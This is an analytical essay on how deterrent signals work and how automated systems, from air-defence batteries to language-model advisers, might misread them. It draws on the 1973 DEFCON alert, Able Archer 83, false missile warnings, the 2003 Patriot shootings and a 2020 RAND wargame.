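# AI Systems and the Misreading of Deterrent Signals Meant for People

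## How states use signals to deter one another

Deterrence is the attempt to dissuade an adversary from an action by convincing it that the consequences would be too severe. States do this largely through deterrent signals, which are acts or statements meant to persuade the adversary in this way. They raise the readiness of their forces, send aircraft carriers toward a crisis, hold exercises, and issue warnings. Sometimes they keep a warning vague on purpose, which strategists call deliberate ambiguity.

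Until recently, the people who sent such signals could assume that other people would read them. Armed forces now use software for part of the reading, including air-defence systems that react to a radar track and language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that assess a crisis for a commander. An automated reader is any software that turns an adversary's observed behaviour into a label, score, recommendation or action. What such software would have to get right depends on what human readers do with a signal, which political scientists have studied since the early nuclear age.

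### What makes a threat work

Textbook accounts give deterrence three requirements. The defending state needs the capability to carry out its threat and hurt the adversary by doing so. It needs credibility, meaning that the adversary believes it would act. It also needs communication, meaning that the adversary receives the threat and understands it. In a briefing on the theory, Reinhardt and Lakkaraju (2019), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, multiply these three factors by a fourth, which is whether the adversary takes the threat into account when it chooses what to do. Deterrence therefore fails if any factor is zero. For example, even an overwhelming arsenal won't deter an adversary that doesn't understand what would trigger its use.

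The political scientist Robert Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception* that one actor deters another by convincing him that the expected punishment for an act outweighs the act's expected value. The expected punishment depends on how bad the punishment would be and how likely it is, both as the adversary estimates them. If a state expects to gain 5 by seizing an island and sees a one-in-five chance of losing 20 to retaliation, the expected punishment is 4 and it goes ahead. Even if the defender is privately certain to retaliate, that certainty does not deter the other side unless the other side shares it.

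A state can also misjudge how severe its threatened punishment will seem to an adversary. President Theodore Roosevelt once warned the factions in a Cuban internal conflict that he would send troops if they raided American property. Jervis recounts that both factions thought American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans. He thought such failures were common because statesmen usually believe their intentions are plain to everyone, and so rarely try to see their actions as the adversary does.

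The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work of the 1960s still frames the subject, argued that deterrence succeeds only if the adversary understands the threat. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) lists what a threat needs on Schelling's account: clear communication, knowledge of what the adversary values, credibility, and an element of reassurance. Reassurance is needed because an adversary that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. It must also understand that it will be spared if it does.

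### Signals, indices and costs

A state can understand a threat without believing it. A state that would back down has as much reason to announce that it will fight as one that would not, so the announcement proves little. Jervis addressed this problem in a 1970 book by distinguishing signals from indices. Jack Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, a survey of his colleague's work, that signals in this sense are easy to produce, whereas an index is evidence that the actor could hardly fake, because producing it demands too much or because it is too deeply part of what the actor is.

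An index can be an action that a state does not intend as a message. Shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, the Soviet Union withdrew the families of its personnel from Egypt, without meaning to signal anything to anyone. *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, part of the Pentagon's official history by the OSD Historical Office, reports that American and Israeli intelligence noticed at once, and that the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, was furious that the evacuation might give his plans away. Neither Washington nor Israel drew the right conclusion, so it did not. CNA (2013), an American defence research organisation, examined Israeli activity during the war that bore on a possible use of nuclear weapons. It judged that Israel had not designed the activity as a signal, that the United States very likely saw it anyway, and that the report of it had no significant effect on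 American decisions.

A costly signal gives a deliberate message the credibility of an index, because a state that did not mean it would not accept the cost. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) divides costly signals into two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty they face only if they fail to follow through, such as voters' anger at a broken public promise. Fearon calls this penalty an audience cost. Many military moves do some of both.

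*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) sets out the payoffs simply enough to work out by hand. In one example, a defender holds territory that a challenger wants. The defender values it at either 10 or 2, and only the defender knows which. In a war, the defender would win and keep the territory with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 2.

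| | Values the territory at 10 | Values the territory at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of fighting | 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 | 0.6 × 2 − 2 = −0.8 |
| Best response to a challenge | Fight, for 4 | Back down, for 0 |
| Result if left alone | 10 | 2 |
| Gain from being left alone | 6 | 2 |
| Left alone after a signal costing 3 | 7 | −1 |

A signal that reduces the sender's payoff by 3 is worthwhile for the resolute defender, who ends with 7 instead of 4. The irresolute defender would end with −1 if it signaled and 0 if it conceded the territory, so it doesn't signal. Any reduction between 2 and 6 separates the two types, provided that the challenger always stays away once it believes the defender would fight. If half of all challengers would come regardless, the signal's expected benefit falls by half, to 3 for the resolute defender and 1 for the irresolute one. A reduction of 3 is then the most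 that even the resolute defender would accept.

The challenger has to interpret the signal. Suppose that it values the territory at 4 and, like the defender, loses 2 by fighting. It gains 4 if the defender yields, but its expected payoff if the defender fights is 0.4 × 4 − 2, a loss of 0.4. It therefore attacks unless it is more than about 91 per cent sure that the defender will resist. If the signal leaves it only 80 per cent sure, it starts a war that leaves both sides worse off than if it had not attacked, even though the defender did everything the theory requires.

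Suppose the irresolute defender instead ties its hands with a public pledge that carries a penalty of 1 if broken. Backing down now yields −1 and fighting −0.8, so it would fight. If the challenger believes this and stays away, the defender never incurs the penalty, which is why Fearon found that tying hands gives a state a better result on average than sinking costs. But if the challenger comes anyway, the defender fights a war it would otherwise have avoided by conceding. A penalty too small to change the defender's choice, such as 0.5, lets it bluff, and challengers who test such pledges sometimes face a defender who is willing to fight.

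The challenger in these models observes the signal perfectly and knows both its cost and what it would be worth to each type of defender. Sawada and colleagues show how much the last of these matters. They let the defender commit publicly, in advance, to a rule linking its later resolve to a costly act. Because the rule prevents imitation, the act no longer has to be expensive, only distinguishable from doing nothing. When the defender is more likely than not to be resolute, the least costly rule reverses the usual meaning of the signal, so that the irresolute defender performs the costly act and the resolute one does nothing. A challenger who saw the act but did not know the rule would mistake an irresolute defender for a resolute one.

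### The alert of October 1973

By 24 October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces were closing around Egypt's Third Army despite a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had arranged days before. That evening the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev (1973), in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, proposed that the two powers send troops together to enforce the ceasefire. If the Americans would not, he wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

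Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, took this as a threat to land Soviet troops in Egypt. Soviet military activity seemed to support his reading. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and the Soviet airlift of supplies to the Arab states had suddenly stopped, as if to free the aircraft for soldiers. These look like good indices because they were large, expensive and hard to stage, but they were misleading. The OSD Historical Office judges that Brezhnev added the sentence himself as a bluff to press the Americans into joint enforcement, and that the Soviet Union had no serious plan to intervene.

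A handful of officials decided on the American reply when they met in the White House at about 10:40 p.m., while President Richard Nixon slept. Nixon was in the middle of the Watergate scandal, and the officials feared that Moscow thought he could no longer act. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, later described the intended message: "We are quite capable of reacting; don't you dare do anything."

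The group used the armed forces to send its signal. At 11:41 p.m. the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered American commands around the world to DEFCON 3. DEFCON is short for "defense readiness condition", and lower numbers mean greater readiness. American forces had not been at such high readiness against the Soviet Union since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Strategic Air Command readied over a thousand aircraft, and commanders cancelled leave. The group worried that Moscow might not notice in time, so it then sent one aircraft carrier into the Mediterranean and another toward Crete, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and told the 82nd Airborne Division to prepare for deployment. A letter in Nixon's name, warning of "incalculable consequences", was to follow at 5:40 a.m. Kissinger had hoped to keep the alert from the American public, but he learned from the radio that the news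 was already out.

The US alert during the Cuban crisis was an example of what Fearon calls sinking costs. Sawada et al. note that Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, told his colleagues that the alert was wearing out large amounts of spare parts and that Moscow would see any lowering of readiness as a sign. But spare parts are a modest expense for a superpower, and using them up came far short of proving that the United States would fight a nuclear war. To judge whether it would, Soviet leaders also had to rely on what they already knew or believed.

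The Soviet Union's ruling committee, the Politburo, met at 11:30 a.m. Moscow time. A Foreign Ministry official who attended described the meeting twenty years later in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* (1993). If his times and the Pentagon's are both right, the leaders met to discuss the alert about an hour before Washington sent the letter that went with it. Brezhnev indignantly asked what the alert had to do with his own message, which he said had stressed acting together. His reaction is some evidence against the view that he had been bluffing, though a leader explaining himself to colleagues might well play down a threat. Washington certainly took the message as a threat. When Nixon later quoted the offending sentence back to Brezhnev in *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, his version referred to failing to act "promptly"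 with Moscow. Brezhnev's text has "jointly", the word on which Brezhnev's own reading depended.

The Politburo split over how to respond. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wanted the Soviet Union to mobilise too. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, proposed calling up 50,000 to 70,000 men and occupying the Golan Heights to save Syria. Others objected that sending troops meant confrontation with the United States, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, said flatly that the Americans would not start a war. Brezhnev then asked whether they might simply not respond. "Nixon became too nervous; let us cool him down," he said, and most of those present welcomed the idea.

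Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, interpreted the same alert differently. In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973), he reported that he had learned of it from radio broadcasts, and he took it for a show to distract attention from Israel's conduct and Nixon's troubles at home. He advised Moscow to protest publicly so that nobody would think it had yielded to pressure.

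Brezhnev's answer reached Kissinger the same day, according to Dobrynin's (1973) *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*. In it, Brezhnev announced 70 Soviet observers for the ceasefire, welcomed American ones, and did not mention the alert. No Soviet troops went to Egypt, and Kissinger told Schlesinger that the alert had succeeded. But Moscow had no plan to send troops, so their absence is poor evidence that the alert worked. Ten days later, Kissinger himself seems to have agreed. A second *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (Dobrynin, 1973), dated 4 November, reports that he called the alert a significant mistake and the fears behind it exaggerated. Kissinger was mending relations when he spoke, so his admission deserves somewhat less weight, but the Pentagon's historians reach much the same conclusion about the fears.

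What Soviet intelligence could observe was bombers, carriers and troops at higher readiness. The people who interpreted the alert brought the rest with them:

- Knowledge of the sender's habits. Brezhnev took the alert for a lapse of nerve in a man he had been dealing with through years of détente, and expected the lapse to pass.
- A picture of American politics, which was central to Dobrynin's reading and much dimmer in the Kremlin. Kissinger's group had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders understood Watergate as well as they did.
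- A sense of timing. The alert came within hours of Brezhnev's letter, and on the day when over 3,000 delegates were arriving in Moscow for a peace congress that he was to address. A military answer would have wrecked the occasion.
- Fear of war. Several speakers said that they would not unleash a third world war, and even Grechko conceded that the army was not ready for immediate action.

With Andropov or Grechko in Brezhnev's chair, the same bombers and carriers might have brought a Soviet mobilisation.

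### Software as the audience

How much of this an automated system could take into account depends on its type. A weapon that reacts to what it senses, such as a missile-defence system that tracks an incoming object and fires when the track meets set conditions, does not receive a letter from a head of state as input. An intent classifier is a trained model that assigns an observed aircraft, ship or unit one of a fixed list of intentions, such as attack or reconnaissance. It can use a wider pattern of movement than a single weapon does, but it can only choose from that list. A language model that advises a commander is one form of decision-support system, which is software that assesses a situation or proposes options while a person decides. It takes in text, so a staff could give it Brezhnev's letter, the order of battle and a file of Watergate coverage.

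The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, made a related distinction in 2020 between software that plans and advises and machines that move, such as drones. In an article discussing a wargame that the RAND Corporation published that year, the foundation argued that deterrent signals are subtle and depend on context, and that machines may fail to understand them. This was a prediction made before today's language models existed. Lonergan allows that software could instead help deterrence by drawing better inferences about an adversary's capabilities and intentions, if its algorithms are reliable and its data are not badly biased.

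The person's role in a decision matters as much as the software. Military writers say a human is in the loop when a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself under supervision, and the person can only step in to stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the decision. The choice often depends on speed. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation observes that waiting for a person during a machine-speed cyberattack would cause a critical delay, so the defence has to run alone. Missile defences can also run alone, or under a supervisor who can intervene, while an AI adviser works slowly enough to allow a person in the loop. Even then, a person who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation can do little except follow it. Brezhnev, by contrast, heard the case for mobilisation from the men making it and could ask them whether the army was ready.

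## What it means for a machine to misread a signal

A reader misreads a signal when it assigns the signal a meaning that the sender did not intend. A radar that reports a missile where none exists has not misread a signal, because nobody sent one. A state that believes a bluff has not misread a signal either, because the bluffer wanted it to believe the threat. A misreading can be harmless. Dobrynin misjudged the purpose of the American alert of October 1973, but he recommended nothing worse than a public protest.

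Showing that somebody misread a signal requires knowing what the sender meant, which is often disputed. Kissinger misread Brezhnev's letter of the same night if Brezhnev sincerely wanted joint action, but if the letter was a bluff, as the Pentagon's historians think, Kissinger understood it just as Brezhnev wished.

### Four ways for a signal to fail

Misreading is only one of the ways in which a deterrent signal can fail. The 1973 alert could have gone wrong in any of these:

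| Failure | What happens | How it might have happened in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signal | The adversary does not detect the act | Soviet intelligence overlooks the change in American readiness |
| Misreading | The adversary detects the act but gives it the wrong meaning | Moscow takes the alert for preparation of a nuclear strike |
| Literal response | The act triggers a fixed rule, even if people on the receiving side know what it means | A standing order mobilises Soviet forces whenever American forces reach DEFCON 3 |
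| Rejection | The adversary understands the threat but doubts it, or accepts the price | Moscow decides that Washington is bluffing and sends troops |

A missed signal is a problem of sensors and communications. An adversary that rejects a signal has understood it, so the problem is usually that the threat was too weak or not credible enough. In the remaining two failures, misreading and literal response, the signal arrives and software can mishandle it.

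The distinction matters to the sender because fixing one failure can make another worse. Kissinger's group moved carriers and bombers so that Moscow would not miss the alert. If Moscow had noticed the alert but mistaken it for preparation for an attack, those movements would have seemed to confirm that reading.

A literal response differs from a misreading because it can happen without anyone being mistaken. A Soviet general could have known that the alert was a warning even as the standing order mobilised his troops. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines several modern versions. An American drone escorting a fighter rams a Chinese drone that has flown too close. Another fires on an air-defence radar because its software labels the radar hostile. Robotic weapons in Korea, programmed to strike if enough northern troops cross the border, go off during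 a large exercise. Leys invented these scenarios but modelled them on real crises and on weapons that armed forces had deployed or prototyped.

Some fixed rules are sensible. Crews can set the Phalanx gun on American warships to engage incoming missiles automatically, because they could lose the ship while waiting for a person to approve. An incoming missile is an attack, so there is no signal to misread. Rules that react to close approaches, radar beams and troop movements are dangerous because states also use these to warn one another.

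### The argument in three premises

The case for worrying about automated readers rests on three premises:

1. Deterrent signals depend on an understanding that the sender and the reader share.
2. Automated readers lack that understanding.
3. They act, or shape what people do, before anyone corrects the error.

The argument that machine misreadings could start wars depends on three premises. The first is that signals don't work through their cost alone, since otherwise software would only have to estimate that cost. The second is that software understands signals less well than people do, since otherwise replacing people with it would add no misreadings. The third is that people don't always catch the errors in time, since otherwise misreadings would waste effort but start no wars.

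CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* describes a case relevant to the claim about shared understanding. In 2016 China captured an American underwater drone and called it a hazard to navigation. The United States replied that the drone was a vessel with sovereign immunity and that the seizure was unlawful. CNA worries that, because states have no settled norms for such craft, one state can cross another's red line without knowing it exists. A good test of the claim would compare similar acts between states that have a settled convention and between states that don't, using records from both sides to establish what each meant and understood.

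A signal that worked on an adversary who knew almost nothing about its sender would count against the premise. Costly signals seem the most likely to do this, but even in models of them, the challenger already knows a good deal about the defender. The premise seems right if it means that a reader needs some background knowledge of this kind, but too strong if it means that both sides must see the world alike.

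The claim that machines lack this understanding is harder to establish. Johnson argues in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that tools which replace human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition will be fundamentally destabilising. He wrote in 2020, before today's language models, and he allows that software might escape some human failings, including groupthink and persisting with a bad investment. The premise also needs a claim about how machines behave, which his argument about their nature does not supply, since a program without empathy might still tell a warning from an attack.

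Researchers could test whether an AI system uses context to interpret a signal by giving people and software the same set of acts, each with a known intended meaning, and then changing the context but not the observable features. For instance, the same bomber alert might come a few hours after an ultimatum in one version and on the date of an annual exercise in another. A person or system that relies on the bombers alone will give the same answer both times. The result would apply only to the system tested, since a missile-defence battery might miss context that a language model would use.

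Testing the claim about late correction requires measuring how long a system's output takes to produce a step that the adversary can see or that nobody can undo, and how long it takes someone to notice a mistake. Incident logs and exercises can supply both measurements. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to settle on an interpretation. They may raise readiness while their analysts are still arguing about what a warning means. If the analysts find the error an hour later, the adversary may already have seen the precaution and begun to react. A person in the loop helps only if that person checks the system's output, and Johnson cites research showing that people often rely on automated advice instead of checking it.

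### RYaN and Able Archer 83

In the early 1980s the KGB and its allies set up a project called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by NATO. They planned to have computers combine the evidence, which brought RYaN closer than any other Cold War project to automating the assessment of enemy intentions.

The project relied on indicators. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which include a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators. Agents were to watch for unusually full car parks at government buildings in Washington, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives, museums evacuating their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. Most are indices in Jervis's sense, since hardly anyone would slaughter livestock just to influence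 what the KGB believed. But a full car park is as consistent with a budget crisis as with a war. The KGB had to infer the meaning from the combination of indicators, which it found the hardest part.

The collectors had little freedom to interpret what they saw. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that stations had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a partly declassified review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, found that stations had to report every two weeks whether or not they had anything new. Two officers in London complained to their chief that Moscow was wrong to expect an attack. Although people carried out this procedure, it was literal and had the fault that critics fear in software: what the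 officers knew about the country they lived in could not affect the result.

The board also described a computer model that compared Soviet power with American power, fixed at 100. The model's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, preferred 70, and treated 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. The model measured strength, and the KGB's analysts inferred intent from it by assuming that a decisively superior America might attack. There was no obvious way to include a reassuring message from Washington in such a calculation. The board found no evidence that the model was tied to Soviet war plans, and could not tell how much it influenced the Politburo.

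The historian Simon Miles doubts that RYaN influenced anyone much. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, he uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc to argue that it was still a research project in 1983. A month before the supposed crisis, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the Stasi that the central decisions had yet to be taken. The list of indicators was not final until 1986. Miles and the board may disagree partly because he is describing a system for combining indicators and the board is describing a model of the balance of power. Where their accounts do conflict, Kryuchkov's private remark to an ally is better evidence than the second-hand reports that the board mostly had to use.

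The supposed crisis was Able Archer 83, an exercise in which NATO staffs practised the release of nuclear weapons from 7 to 11 November 1983. The exercise was annual, but this time the staffs used new procedures, and their messages simulated moving forces from normal readiness to a general alert. According to Miles, the White House kept President Ronald Reagan, his vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. Their absence was a signal of restraint, an act or omission meant to show that one does not intend to attack or escalate.

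Soviet forces reacted to the exercise more strongly than in earlier years. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported more than 36 reconnaissance flights, a halt to all other flying between 4 and 10 November, and helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board had little doubt that the Soviets were worried, but found it hard to gauge how much. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, republished a memorandum by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots after the State Department had removed it from an official history. Perroots, a senior air force intelligence officer in Europe during the exercise, wrote that one Soviet air army's alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In reply, two senior CIA officials agreed that the alert had been abnormally high.

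The Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, complained just after the exercise that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment. The National Security Archive (2018) found his warning at the start of a Soviet military article that made the same complaint about the 1983 exercises in general. These complaints show that Soviet officers saw the possibility of confusion, but not that they were confused that week.

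Miles has a good deal of evidence that they were not. East German officers described the scenario accurately beforehand, and said that its nuclear stage served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. The Stasi's spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened every hour to the circuits that NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo's next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. Miles also says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear use, and a frightened general staff would hardly have relaxed then. This last point depends on the date being right, because the American board says only that the alert was over by 11 November.

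The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The American evidence is mainly about what air units did, while Miles's is mainly about what governments believed. Commanders in Poland and East Germany may well have taken dangerous precautions even if the Politburo paid the exercise little attention. There is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a strike, and most of it comes from Gordievsky. Still, officials who later denied any scare had reputations to protect, and according to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, the matter will probably stay open until Russia releases more KGB files.

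Able Archer is a weaker example of machine misreading than its fame suggests. Historians have no RYaN report from November 1983, and nobody has produced a computer warning about the exercise. If anyone misread it, people did, perhaps encouraged by a reporting system that favoured alarm. They also had the spy in Brussels and the monitored circuits, which could correct a misreading and didn't depend on counting indicators. Schaefer and colleagues recount that in August 1984 the deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence spoke to the Stasi about the problem of "not getting deceived" by the indicators.

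The clearest lesson for automation comes from the American side. Perroots saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the readiness of American forces. The board noted that the officers in charge acted on instinct because they had no guidance on what such an alert might mean. The CIA officials wrote that another officer in Perroots's position might have recommended a precautionary alert, with serious consequences. An automated system that matched each Soviet alert with an American one would have raised American readiness.

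### Two false missile warnings

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, the Soviet warning satellites signalled a mass launch of American missiles. The system was about a year old and gave at most 25 minutes' notice. Miles writes that the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, immediately judged the alarm to be false, and that the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement. The usual explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

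The Petrov alarm was a sensor error. No American had done anything, so there was no signal to misread. The incident does help show how such errors can be corrected, because the alarm went to a person and triggered no automatic response, and both he and his superiors were ready to distrust the equipment. In 1985 Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, noted that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought Soviet machines deserved the same scepticism. Miles takes the episode as evidence that the General Staff did not expect an attack, since officers who did would have questioned Petrov harder. If he is right, the General Staff's belief about American intentions, which no satellite could have supplied, helped correct the error.

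The alarm of January 1995 began with a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw what could have been a missile from a submarine. Norway had notified Moscow in advance, but the notice never reached the crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who had the case used to authorise a nuclear launch open in front of him. As RSIS observes, Russia's leaders had to judge whether the launch was a genuine threat before they responded. They watched the track for several minutes, until it was clear the rocket was not heading for Russia.

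The only message in this case was the notification, and it never reached the people who needed it. The signal was missed because the channel between a ministry and a radar station failed. A more skilled interpreter at the radar screen would have helped only by guessing what the letter said. The meaning of a radar track can depend heavily on such a letter. Software designed to receive the track but not the diplomatic mail is always in the same position as the radar crews.

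### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles, and nobody corrected the errors in time. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks incoming objects, classifies them and can fire with little or no human input. In March, one battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. The jet was apparently not transmitting the code that would have identified it as friendly. In April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 fighter that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

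In these shootings, the software misidentified the aircraft before any question arose about what the pilots meant. Neither pilot was trying to deter anyone. The closest thing to a signal was the British jet's code, a request not to shoot that apparently was never sent. The shootings therefore provide no evidence about whether machines understand threats.

These two cases are much better evidence that people may fail to correct a machine in time. Leys cites a finding that the operators had been trained to trust the software when threats left too little time for human reactions. Johnson reports that army investigators counted excessive reliance on automation among the causes. A person could have stopped the launch in both cases, and formally the human role was much like Petrov's. But the time available, the training, and the crew's expectations were different. Iraq really was firing missiles,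 whereas the Soviet General Staff, if Miles is right, was not expecting an attack.

Together, these cases support the claim about late correction but barely test the claim that machines lack understanding. The record doesn't show software receiving a deterrent signal and misreading it in any of them.

### People misread signals too

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Kryuchkov told the Stasi that the Soviet authorities had been "absolutely convinced" they were dealing with a spy plane. They had reached that conclusion without an algorithm. Leaders also misjudge deliberate messages, as both Cuban factions did when Theodore Roosevelt threatened to intervene. Critics of automated readers therefore have to show that using them leads to more harm from misreading than leaving the work to people,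 not just that the systems make mistakes.

Software that misreads fewer signals than people do is not necessarily safer. Suppose a human staff misreads 20 signals out of 100, and colleagues catch 15 of the errors before anyone acts. Software misreads only 10, but its operators trust it and catch just 2. That leaves 8 errors uncorrected, compared with 5 for the staff. If the operators caught 6, only 4 would remain, and the software would be the safer choice. Errors also differ greatly in severity, and a hundred misreadings like Dobrynin's would do less damage than one that set off a mobilisation.

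The Forge, a publication of the Australian defence department, makes a similar reply to the argument that automation reduces human error. It holds that the rate of error matters less than the number and severity of undetected errors. This is right in general, but the evidence it offers comes from airliner autopilots, drones and targeting systems, not from the reading of threats. It cites error rates of up to 10 per cent for some advanced military systems but gives no rate for people doing the same work, so the figures don't show whether the systems make more errors than people do.

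A fair comparison would also give people and machines the same information and time. The Politburo had a morning to discuss the alert of 1973 and the Patriot crew had about a minute, so the better outcome in Moscow is weak evidence that people read signals better than machines. In practice, the choice is usually between people working alone and people working with software. A program that showed an anxious staff that NATO held the same exercise every November might prevent a misreading, even if nobody would trust it to decide anything.

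Real crises are poorly suited to such comparisons, which require knowing the right answer. Historians still disagree about how Moscow interpreted the NATO exercise Able Archer, even after four decades and research in several archives. In a simulated crisis, researchers can give both sides the same facts, put machines into one side's forces, and ask the players afterwards what they meant by each move.

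## The RAND wargame on deterrence and thinking machines

In 2020 the RAND Corporation, a non-profit American research institution, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. It describes a wargame in which people played out a crisis in East Asia between states whose forces relied heavily on AI. The game ended with a missile attack on American and Japanese warships. In its clearest misunderstanding, a machine chose a move whose purpose the people facing it could not see. Critics of using machines to interpret signals mostly fear the reverse, that machines will misunderstand people.

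### The scenario and the players

In the scenario, China has become the dominant power in the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance it. All of them have autonomous systems. Wong said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that her team wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if states make decisions at machine speed. They had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy only each other, without anyone caring or even noticing.

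In the wargame, China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had crews aboard its vessels because it had been slow to modernise them. Japan and the United States, on the other side, kept people in charge of decisions and relied more on unmanned craft.

The sequence of moves comes from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's retelling, with some details from Wong's interview and RAND's summary of the report. None of these sources gives the number of players, their backgrounds, or the method for deciding what a machine would do.

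How a game represents a machine affects how its results should be interpreted. A game can use working software, rules and dice, or a person who imagines what the machine would do. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), from another RAND project of the same year, represented autonomous combat vehicles by changing the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game. Anyone who doubts the results can ask whether the statistics were realistic. When a person plays the machine, its strange choices reflect only that person's idea of how a machine would be strange. In Wong's game, human players did at least decide for themselves how much autonomy to give their systems.

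### From a cyberattack to a missile strike

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's centralised AI decision-support system. If the Americans meant this as a warning, it was unclear, because Chinese commanders could also have taken it for the start of a larger attack. The attack had little effect on the carrier, which was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi.

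Japan and the United States then held a large joint exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. The exercise was plainly a deterrent signal, meant to show China how well the two allies could defend themselves. They set the missile defences on their warships to full autonomy. China only watched, and neither side lost anything.

China next tried a limited blockade of Japan. Its AI sent a single destroyer to close a single port. The move bewildered the American side, which saw no point in it. The blockade failed, again without losses.

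A one-ship blockade could be a deliberately mild warning, a test of how Japan would react, or a rehearsal for something bigger. If a Chinese admiral had chosen it, the Americans could have considered what he hoped to gain. To explain a program's choice, they would have needed to know its goal and the data it was using, which an adversary would be unlikely to share.

After this failure, China took a harder line and began unrestricted submarine operations, a naval term for attacking merchant ships without warning. It used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. The campaign threatened Japan and its ally and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship, killing no one.

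The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that China may have seen these attacks as low-risk because nobody was aboard the aircraft. But the allies decided that China's behaviour had become unacceptable and sank a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. Wong recalled that the game was different after that.

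China seems to have misjudged how its opponents would view the loss of a machine. This could happen without an algorithm misreading anything. Each side had to guess what the other would tolerate, as in the 2016 dispute over a captured American underwater drone.

China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus. The ships defended themselves but suffered some damage and casualties. Japan and the United States pulled back out of missile range, China declared victory, and the game ended. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if play had continued. China may have mistaken the withdrawal for the end of the fight, which would be another misreading, though a government can also declare victory without believing it.

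### Autonomy settings as signals

RAND reports that players set their systems to different levels of autonomy during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. This kind of threat is odd because a state makes it by giving up some control over its own weapons. It resembles what Fearon calls tying hands, in that a leader who might lose his nerve can make his threat more believable by arranging for a machine to carry it out.

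In the earlier example of the disputed territory, the irresolute defender would give way if challenged. Suppose it now sets its weapons to fight automatically. A challenger that is sure of this expects to lose 0.4 by attacking, so it stays away and the defender keeps the territory without fighting.

But suppose the challenger thinks there is a one-in-five chance that somebody will switch the weapons off in time. Its expected payoff from attacking is now 0.8 × −0.4 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.48, so it attacks. If the weapons stay on, both sides end up worse off than if the defender had conceded. A human supervisor who can stop the weapons makes an accident less likely but also makes the threat less convincing.

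The adversary also has to know about the setting. A change of mode inside a ship's combat system is much harder to see from outside than the bombers and carriers of 1973, and it is easy to reverse. A state can announce the change, but so can a state that has left its weapons under human control.

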